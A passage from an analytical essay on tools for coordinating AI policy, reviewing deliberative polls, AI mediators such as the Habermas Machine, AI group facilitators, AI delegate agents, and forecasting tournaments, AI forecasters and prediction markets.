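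In another check, the researchers used the control group's 2019 answers, including their opinions of Trump and Biden, to build a statistical model of how they intended to vote, then used it to predict the participants' votes. The predictions were about right for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with moderate, slightly left-leaning policy views. Some of the 24-point difference may therefore reflect differences that already existed between the groups.

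Fishkin and colleagues attribute the effect to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than controls did and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Ten months later, they were also better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress, although they had not improved at this by the end of the weekend.

The researchers estimate that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and by about 6 points in the middling group. These effects are much smaller than the headline difference. If every extra Biden vote came from Trump, widening Biden's lead by 24 points would take a 12-point rise in his support. The 2-point estimate also assumes that no unmeasured trait influenced both people's change of views and their vote.

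Fishkin and colleagues are not troubled that opinions reverted, because a deliberative poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a one-off consultation, but less reassuring if deliberation is supposed to sustain a common rule on AI, since the best rule in Gan's race model has to hold for almost six years.

### Deliberative polls on AI

The most relevant recent case is *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in October 2025. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. It covered proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, and participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that build and use AI.

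The Colorado sample is small. Any percentage from 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the poll is better suited to finding large changes than modest ones. The subject matters more for this comparison. The act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, such as applicants for jobs or housing, and not generative AI. Views on it say little about whether the public would accept a limit on the speed of frontier development. (A larger forum the following month, with 503 people in the United States and India, dealt with AI agents and had the backing of technology companies, as the lab describes in *People Shaping AI*.)

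The best source of detailed figures on how discussion changes opinions about AI is an older poll on generative AI, which researchers ran with Meta in four countries in 2023. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed the poll, which had 44 questions, 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls. Participants met online in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue and limited each turn to 45 seconds.

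Disagreement among participants, measured by the variance of their answers, fell on 40 questions and rose on four. The median change was a 9.3% drop. But disagreement also fell by 5.8% among controls, who only answered the same survey twice, so most of the convergence might have happened without any discussion.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much people's order changed when ranked by their support for a proposal. The median rank correlations in the paper imply that the order flipped for about 34% of pairs of people after deliberation, and for about 31% of pairs in the control group. Opinions about AI policy seem to be unstable even when nobody is trying to change them, and the discussions made them only slightly more so. The discussions did help some people form a view, as the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed in the control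 group.

### Who comes, and what changes their minds

Inviting people at random doesn't guarantee a random group of participants. People who agree to spend a weekend in Dallas may be unusually open to persuasion, whereas members of the control group only have to fill in questionnaires. In America in One Room, the two groups began with very similar attitudes to people who strongly disagreed with them and did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, which is some reassurance. In the generative AI poll, researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate or not, but they could analyse only those who completed both surveys, and people who dislike long discussions had more reason to drop out of the deliberating group.

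It is also hard to know which part of a deliberative poll changes people's opinions. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments by Farrar and colleagues in 2010 and Sandefur and colleagues in 2020, in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion matters.

Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a third event, a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants from American colleges, to find out what in the discussions changed people's opinions. They used a language model to code 6,232 statements for support, for novelty and for whether the speaker backed up the point with examples. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and so did their members who had stayed silent on that topic. The link was stronger when speakers justified what they said, but new ideas made no detectable difference.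 These findings are correlations, so the briefing could have changed people's minds before they voiced their new opinions in the discussion. If the pattern is causal, though, a tool that gets decision-makers to argue their case may change their opinions more than one that only sends them information.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on one smaller component of deliberation, reflecting on the topic beforehand. Revel divided 1,173 Americans into 391 small groups. Before the discussion, participants in some groups reflected with a chatbot instructed not to steer them, some reflected unaided, and some did neither. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups with no reflection, and 0.27 higher than groups that reflected unaided. This means a randomly chosen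 chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen group with no reflection about 59% of the time. The gain in discussion quality is modest, and better discussion does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

None of this research can directly measure whether discussion improves judgement, because nobody can mark an opinion on refugees or the minimum wage as correct. Researchers instead measure knowledge, reasons, changes of opinion and convergence. Knowledge is the closest of these to better judgement, and participants in deliberative polls tend to gain it. Convergence is weaker evidence because a group can also agree on a mistake.

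### Do groups become more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned, which he calls the "law of group polarization". He thinks this happens because the group hears mostly arguments for its own side and because people adjust their views to match those around them. Other researchers have found that partisans pick apart opposing arguments and accept arguments for their own side uncritically, so even a balanced discussion might entrench their views.

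Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes these conditions. Random assignment mixes people with different views, and the briefing, moderators and experts supply arguments that a one-sided group would miss. The private questionnaire reduces the pressure to conform. People should also care more about accuracy when they have to explain their reasons to others.

The Dallas results fit this reply but don't prove it, because every participant had both balance and moderation. Testing it would require comparing similar groups with and without balance or moderation. Research on deliberation in general is divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers in which about half reported more polarisation and half reported less, though researchers define polarisation in many ways.

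Balanced, moderated discussion doesn't guarantee agreement either. In a 2022 poll on the metaverse, which had 6,342 participants and used the same online platform, disagreement rose on 28 of 71 questions, compared with two in the control group. People with extreme views still moved towards the middle slightly more than controls did, so this is not quite what Sunstein describes. People can discover through discussion that they disagree about something they hadn't thought through.

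### From citizens to the people who build AI

Even if deliberation reliably brought the public together, public division may not be what holds back AI policy. In Dallas, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarised. Americans also already agree on a good deal about AI. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports majorities in both parties for five regulatory proposals, even among people receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. A deliberative poll could show that such support persists after people hear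 opposing arguments, and help settle details that an ordinary survey can't, but it would probably not create much new demand for regulation.

The results would then have to reach someone with power. Leighninger observes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026) that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that have no effect. On AI, policymakers "are not really listening", according to the subtitle of *Lost in Translation* (2025). Participants could also influence policy by voting, but a few hundred engaged people can't swing a national election. Fishkin and colleagues hope to reach far more people through automated online groups or a national holiday for deliberation.

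Advocates could instead try to get the decision-makers themselves to deliberate. Company leaders and senior officials choose whom they talk to, and many work among people who share their outlook. No organiser can assign a chief executive to a random group, so Sunstein's warning seems to apply to them more directly than Fishkin's reply does. If they agreed to take part, a balanced process might help them more than it helps ordinary voters.

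The warmer feelings between Democrats and Republicans are probably the most relevant result for such an attempt. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster falls as rivals mind each other's success less. But voters in Dallas lost nothing by thinking better of the other party, whereas leaders of rival labs who came to trust each other would still face the commercial pressure in Gan's model, where arriving a month earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the market.

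## Experiments with AI as mediator or facilitator

A deliberative poll needs briefing papers, experts and trained moderators, and one such poll, America in One Room, took a long weekend. If language models could do some of this work, people could deliberate far more often, including officials and company staff who would never join a random sample. Researchers have mostly tested two roles for the AI. A mediator collects people's views in private and drafts a text for the group to accept. A facilitator joins a live discussion to summarise, ask questions and draw out quiet members.

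### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

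1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate "group statements", each meant to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as ballots in an election and keeps the winning draft. It runs this process several times to produce a few statements.
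5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The software uses the opinions and critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants rank these, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. If three of the 16 drafts make nearly the same popular proposal, a less popular draft can't win just because supporters of that proposal are divided among the three.

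Unlike in a deliberative poll, the participants never talk to each other. They see only the statements that the software generates from everyone's opinions.

### Preference, agreement and minority views

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, and the machine wrote its statement in seconds instead of minutes. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, with some training and the promise of a bonus for each winning statement. They wrote only a first draft, because this experiment had no critique stage.

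The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. In the three main samples, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may like a text more once they have put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the software drafted some of the statements without using them. Groups still ranked the statements drafted with the critiques higher.

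The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. This score rose by about eight points on average. In the first main sample, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score did not change among another 372 people, who rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, so reading other people's views was evidently not enough to raise it. But these people could not reply to one another, so the comparison is little evidence of how the machine would fare against an ordinary conversation.

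It is also unclear how much of the convergence depended on AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged to a similar extent when the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure of private opinions and a shared draft may have been the cause. Participants also reported no change of view in 60% of rounds.

A system that seeks approval may write for the majority. To test this, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced each statement. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had an estimated weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques, somewhat more than their share of the group. People still drifted towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while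 the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The largest test outside the usual online samples was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to resemble the UK population. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

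The researchers checked whether the AI's slant had caused these shifts. Groups whose statements leaned towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check would not show whether the AI's choice of arguments had swayed people.

The assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes, and the Habermas Machine can't check facts itself. If participants' opinions are ill-informed, the statement it produces may be too. None of these experiments tested whether participants' judgement improved.

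### The developers' case and some objections

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by several of the machine's developers, starts from what Fishkin calls a trilemma between three democratic goals: counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having people think the issues through. Elections achieve the first two without much deliberation. Deliberative polls achieve the first and third, but only for a small sample. Online forums can be open and deliberative, but organised groups may dominate them. The paper argues that an AI mediator might ease the trade-off because it can read far more opinions than a person can.

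They illustrate the need for speed with the reform of kidney allocation in the United States. Public consultation produced a formula that doctors and patients widely praised, but it took 20 years, which is longer than policymakers have for frontier AI. Still, the Habermas Machine's advantage in scale is so far theoretical. The 2024 experiments tested it only on small groups, although the researchers noted that a newer model could take in a thousand opinions at once.

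The essay bases its argument about fairness on the machine's explicit voting rule for picking a statement, which lets designers see how people's preferences are combined and change the rule, for instance to give minorities more weight. Using rankings also makes it harder for participants to gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But a neural network predicts those rankings, so the rule's fairness depends on the predictions. The developers therefore want to keep checking the mediator with interpretability tools, which examine how a model works internally. Interpretability is a branch of alignment research, so here the coordination tool and technical alignment complement each other.

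Others object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be steered towards it. Such critics often complain that approval of the final text isn't enough, because participants must also be able to trace and contest how the system has represented them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes a smaller role, in which AI prompts people to reflect, groups similar opinions and moderates, but never draws conclusions for them.

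AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. Those already sceptical of AI were the most reluctant, and a process meant to settle AI policy would need to include them.

### Sharing facts and still choosing badly

Researchers can more easily test whether a group decides well when the task has a right answer. Psychologists often use a hidden-profile task, in which they divide the facts among the members so that the best option looks worse than another to each of them. The group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. Groups often fail, partly because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already has.

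In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research tested an AI facilitator on a task of this kind. Professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so a good automated one would help many groups that now have none. The researchers recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

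There were ten facts about each city. With good facts counted as +1, bad facts as −1 and neutral facts as 0, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each of the five members saw only some of the facts, and in every member's set Myloria scored 3 while Eldoron scored only 1 or 2. All five therefore had reason to prefer the wrong city when they entered the discussion.

The researchers randomly assigned groups to receive no help, a single message encouraging everyone to share, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator running on GPT-4o. The human facilitators were again ordinary participants. Neither kind of facilitator knew anything about the cities. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it, and it often called on silent members by name.

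Groups with the AI facilitator brought up about 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, a clear improvement, but they did not make better choices. The table's third column gives the proportion of groups that would have picked Eldoron if they had simply added up the facts they discussed.

| Help | Every member added a new fact | Discussed facts favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
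| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI facilitator's effect on the final choice, compared with no help, runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

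The gap between the last two columns is more informative. With an AI facilitator, the facts raised in discussion favoured Eldoron in 63% of groups, but only 23% chose it, so at least 40% of groups did not choose the city their own discussion favoured. Comments about Myloria were more closely linked to the final choice than comments about its rivals. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members kept judging new facts by their first impression. They also quote Alan Dennis's 1996 remark that giving such groups information does not make them think.

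Some groups may have had good reason to choose Myloria, such as caring more about transport than about humidity. But groups in earlier studies did much better on hidden-profile tasks when every member had all the facts from the start, which suggests that members' starting impressions make group decisions worse.

### A trial in which decisions improved

A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. Candidate A was the best choice because A had four "exceptional" ratings and the other two candidates had three each, but the ratings were again split between the members.

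The facilitator ran on GPT-5. After each new message, it estimated how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate against an emerging consensus. It intervened only if one of these options scored above 70 out of 100. Depending on the group, it wrote either to everyone or to each member privately.

All three members chose candidate A in 15 of the 46 groups (33%) with no facilitator, and in 26 of 46 (57%) with either version of the facilitator. Members of groups with the shared facilitator also revealed more of their private information about A, an average of 2.3 items compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. The increase was not significant in groups where the facilitator sent private messages, although those groups succeeded just as often.

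Several features made this task easier than choosing a city. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so no group began with a shared wrong favourite. Participants also knew the counting rule, and they had much less to count themselves because the facilitator's summaries listed the exceptional ratings mentioned so far for each candidate. The facilitator didn't know the ratings, but its instructions named the subjects on which members held private information. An outsider in a real meeting would seldom know that much. The trial also used a newer model and smaller groups, so it is unclear which difference from the city experiment mattered most.

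The definition of success also complicates the result. A group succeeded only if it voted unanimously for A, the right candidate, and both versions of the facilitator multiplied the odds of a unanimous vote by more than four. Suppose half of the unaided groups had been unanimous and two thirds of those had picked A, so that a third of all unaided groups succeeded. If the facilitator raised unanimity to 80% and two thirds of unanimous groups still picked A, 53% would succeed, which is close to the real figure. These proportions are invented, but they show that much of the improvement could have come from groups agreeing more often rather than from groups getting better at finding the right candidate.

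Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. Their experiment is still the best evidence so far that an AI facilitator can improve a group's decision. The participants were strangers who met once over text, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the benefit extends to established teams or to problems without a correct answer.

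### Dividing real charity money

Most group decisions have no right answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three how to divide $7,200 in real donations among charities. In each of three rounds, members individually split a budget among three charities, discussed the choice for five minutes and then split it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the donations.

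The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators running on three commercial models. The second, with 675 people, compared two kinds of AI facilitator with no facilitator. One kind mainly summarised, while the other looked for common failures, such as agreeing too early, and tried to correct them.

Neither kind significantly increased agreement, which had little room to grow because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. Everyone had the same information about the charities and few reasons to disagree.

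Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but in the transcripts speaking turns were about as unevenly divided as before. Right after each round, people with a facilitator rated how well they had been heard at 4.4 out of 5, and people without one rated it at 4.5. In the first study, participants' two favorite models were the ones that wrote the most, roughly five times as many words as the three humans combined. Parisi and colleagues call the mismatch an "illusion of inclusion".

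The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the failure-correcting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Three charities shared each budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of the average share. Nobody had instructed the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. The transcripts suggest that they repeated participants' unusual proposals in their summaries, which made those proposals more prominent and perhaps more respectable.

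The researchers found this while exploring the data rather than in a planned test. With nine charities, a few chance differences would be unsurprising, but one this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The finding matters for the smaller role some critics recommend, because a facilitator that only summarises can still influence the outcome.

The risk would be greater in a negotiation about AI. The Habermas Machine and these facilitators come from Google DeepMind, one of the competitors that a common rule would bind. Its rivals would have good reason to test such a mediator for bias before accepting it, and small unintended shifts are hard to detect in a single negotiation, since detecting one in the charity study took hundreds of groups.

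Some of the other drawbacks look easier to fix. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 432 facilitated conversations and write rules for when and how to intervene. They then tested the resulting facilitator in 462 new conversations. It used 29% fewer words than facilitators with instructions written by experts, and participants reported feeling more comfortable speaking and experiencing less friction. The two sets of conversations took place at different times with different people, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. The comparison also covers participants' experience and whether they reached agreement, but not whether their decisions were sound.

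### Liking, agreeing and deciding well

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Habermas Machine selects drafts that people are likely to approve of, and they did. Its groups often started out divided, so they had room to move closer together, while the charity groups had very little. Only the two hidden-profile experiments compared the group's choice with a correct answer, and in those the benefit depended on the task. A tool can succeed by one measure and fail by another. For example, a developer that judged its facilitator by user ratings would have counted the charity experiment as a success.

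For AI policy, deciding well is probably the most important of the three, and AI companies are in something like a hidden-profile task. Each knows the results of its own safety tests and its own near misses, and judging the danger well may require combining this information. But participants in the experiments had nothing to lose by sharing what they knew. They held back through inattention or shyness, which a facilitator can address by asking. In Ding's model of safety warnings, by contrast, a laboratory may stay silent because a warning could reveal its lead and spur its rivals on, and a facilitator's question would not remove that motive.

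A mediator like the Habermas Machine might be more useful where governments or companies already want an agreement but can't settle on the wording. Tessler and colleagues list diplomatic negotiation among its possible uses. But their participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting age, whereas a company that endorsed a limit on its research would have to abide by it.

### Letting AI representatives deliberate

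Even a fast mediator needs people to write opinions and read drafts, so some researchers want AI agents to do this on people's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and records their views in writing. The agent can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name, propose group statements and rank other agents' proposals. A voting rule like the Habermas Machine's selects the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an example to check.

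By the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from their stored records were more alike than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from records began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The language models' own habits may have displaced the users' views, but the comparison included only 33 opinions from fresh interviews. Agents with longer records of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

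Users could correct opinions that misrepresented them, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system, only eight ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues treat the low number as a weakness because correction is the main safeguard against an agent that misrepresents its user.

They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with two language models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents, but these were vague. The two judges scored them 1.5 and 2.2 on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Asking a single model for a specific statement raised the scores to 2.9 and 3.9, but the result represented the agents somewhat less well. Anyone drafting a common rule on AI would face the same trade-off, because companies can't be held to a limit unless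 it specifies who must do what and by when.

People who delegate deliberation to an agent may also lose its main benefit, which is hearing arguments that could change their minds. A chief executive who sends an agent has not heard the case against racing ahead, but still makes the final decision, whatever the agents agree on. Low and colleagues say that users might change their minds after reading the winning statement, but their platform can't yet measure whether they do.

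## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets: accuracy and its limits

Most of the questions in the deliberation experiments had no right answer, so researchers could seldom tell whether a group had judged well. Forecasts are easier to score because they give a probability for an event that either happens by a set date or doesn't. Years of scoring show that some methods improve judgement, at least on questions that resolve within about a year. Forecasts of AI progress have been much less accurate. Tournaments and markets can hardly score the questions that matter most here, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how a pause in AI development would change that likelihood.

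### From a belief or a price to a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks a treaty has a 70% chance of passing this year. Saying 70% earns a score of 0.09 if the treaty passes (0.3²) and 0.49 if it fails (0.7²), so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% to sound more certain would worsen the expected score to 0.25. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

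A prediction market measures the same belief through betting. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the treaty passes. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 50% expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until nobody sees a profit worth taking. The price then serves as the crowd's probability, with more weight on people who bet more. It is only approximate, because trading costs money and traders could earn interest elsewhere.

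### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political experts in the 1980s. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the experts were barely more accurate than chance. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a contest to see whether anyone could do better. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers and submitted probabilities on questions such as whether a certain leader would lose power by a certain date. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the others so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

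The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. In the first year it randomly assigned them to receive training in probability, training in scenario thinking, or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but with access to other people's forecasts, or in a team. Mellers and colleagues reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that both probability training and teamwork improved accuracy.

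In less than an hour, the training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average estimates when they had several. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports a larger gain from teamwork, with teams 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

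After the first year, the project put its best 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into their own teams, and their lead grew. That gain is harder to interpret than the others because the project had chosen these people for their skill, and they probably also worked harder once they had the title.

The last improvement came from how the project combined forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense because forecasters have different evidence. If ten people each say 70% for partly different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would probably be more than 70% confident.

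These adjustments determined whether the project's polls were more accurate than its markets. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers had weighted and adjusted them, and their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. An organisation that doesn't want its staff betting on its plans can therefore get forecasts at least as good by asking them for probabilities, provided that it tracks their accuracy and combines their answers carefully.

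### AI forecasters

Until recently, anyone who wanted a forecast of this quality on their own question had to hire superforecasters. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. AI systems now do the job for far less. Most are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information and discards what is irrelevant. It then collects forecasts from several models, and another model reviews their reasoning before settling on a probability.

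In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting site Metaculus. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). The result was still uncertain on 20 August, when a bot led but humans held second and third place, according to standings reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

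A high rank in the Cup can partly reflect diligence. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot that Metaculus built on a general-purpose Google model came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. Only 51 entrants had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among those. Winning outright takes more than diligence, because the winner also has to beat the diligent humans.

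Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The questions are about the near future. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the example of how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Metaculus calculates points from the logarithms of the probabilities, so a 20-point lead means that the professionals gave roughly 22% more probability to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

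The best professionals may still have an edge, because four of them outscored every individual bot that summer. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, perhaps because the weaker bots added noise and many bots run on the same few models and make the same mistakes.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, also shows a tie between superforecasters and the best AI systems. Its index gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to someone who answers 50% every time. Harford found that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 on average, and language models without special tuning just over 61. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

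The tie on ForecastBench deserves less confidence than the one on Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, found that the superforecasters' published index had dropped 4.7 points in four months because the scale had changed, while their underlying score stayed the same.

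About half of the dispute concerns questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets. The institute considers these the better test of judgement because they are often about one-off events that no table of past data can settle. But forecasters see the current market price before they answer, and a bot that just copied it would look excellent. *The copier line* calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it.

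Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that such bots will also copy the market's mistakes. It describes a case in which news about the US Federal Reserve moved the markets while the company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the superforecasters were right. This is one example from a company that sells human forecasts, but the worry is reasonable because a bot's forecast adds little if it repeats a number anyone can look up.

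Officials who read AI forecasts instead of making their own may also miss out on practice in doubting. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind.

### Public markets and the people who game them

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how prediction markets grew from a semi-legal hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry by mid-2026. Their prices are hard to improve on across a broad set of questions, as the ForecastBench figures show, but individual prices can be well off. Alexander met a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the two largest exchanges. Such profits are compatible with the ForecastBench figures because a benchmark scores a forecaster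 on every question, while a trader can wait for the few prices that are plainly wrong.

Clinton and Huang (2025), political scientists at Vanderbilt University, examined more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections. They found that 93% of markets on the small exchange PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, both large exchanges. The exchanges offered different questions, so these percentages aren't a fair comparison. But prices for the same contract also differed between exchanges, gaps that traders would have closed in an efficient market, so more money evidently doesn't guarantee a better price.

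Trading volume is also an unreliable guide to how much information a price contains. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years came from traders who were probably trading with themselves or accomplices.

People can also manipulate the outcome of a bet. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. Others have manipulated the ruling on what happened. Polymarket lets the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed results. In March 2025 a large holder swung the vote on a contract about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. The contract paid out as "yes" although the two countries had not reached a deal, and Polymarket refused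 refunds.

Traders with secret information have been even more conspicuous. Shortly before US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, someone using a new Polymarket account bet about $32,000 that he would soon be out of office and made roughly $400,000. The next month, Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations.

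Insider trading makes prices more accurate, so it could help prediction markets warn about AI. AI company staff know safety test results that outsiders don't, and a market would pay them to reveal those results. But trading on them would breach their employers' confidence. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for trading on confidential information in prediction markets. Some insiders would also have a reason to want a safety failure if they could profit from it.

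The usefulness of a forecast for coordination also depends on the question. Polymarket has offered contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. If insiders made those prices accurate, they would give a public ranking of competitors, and in some of the formal models that kind of information makes close races more dangerous. A market on whether a company will break a safety commitment would be closer to the monitoring that improves outcomes in those models.

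### How forecasters did on AI

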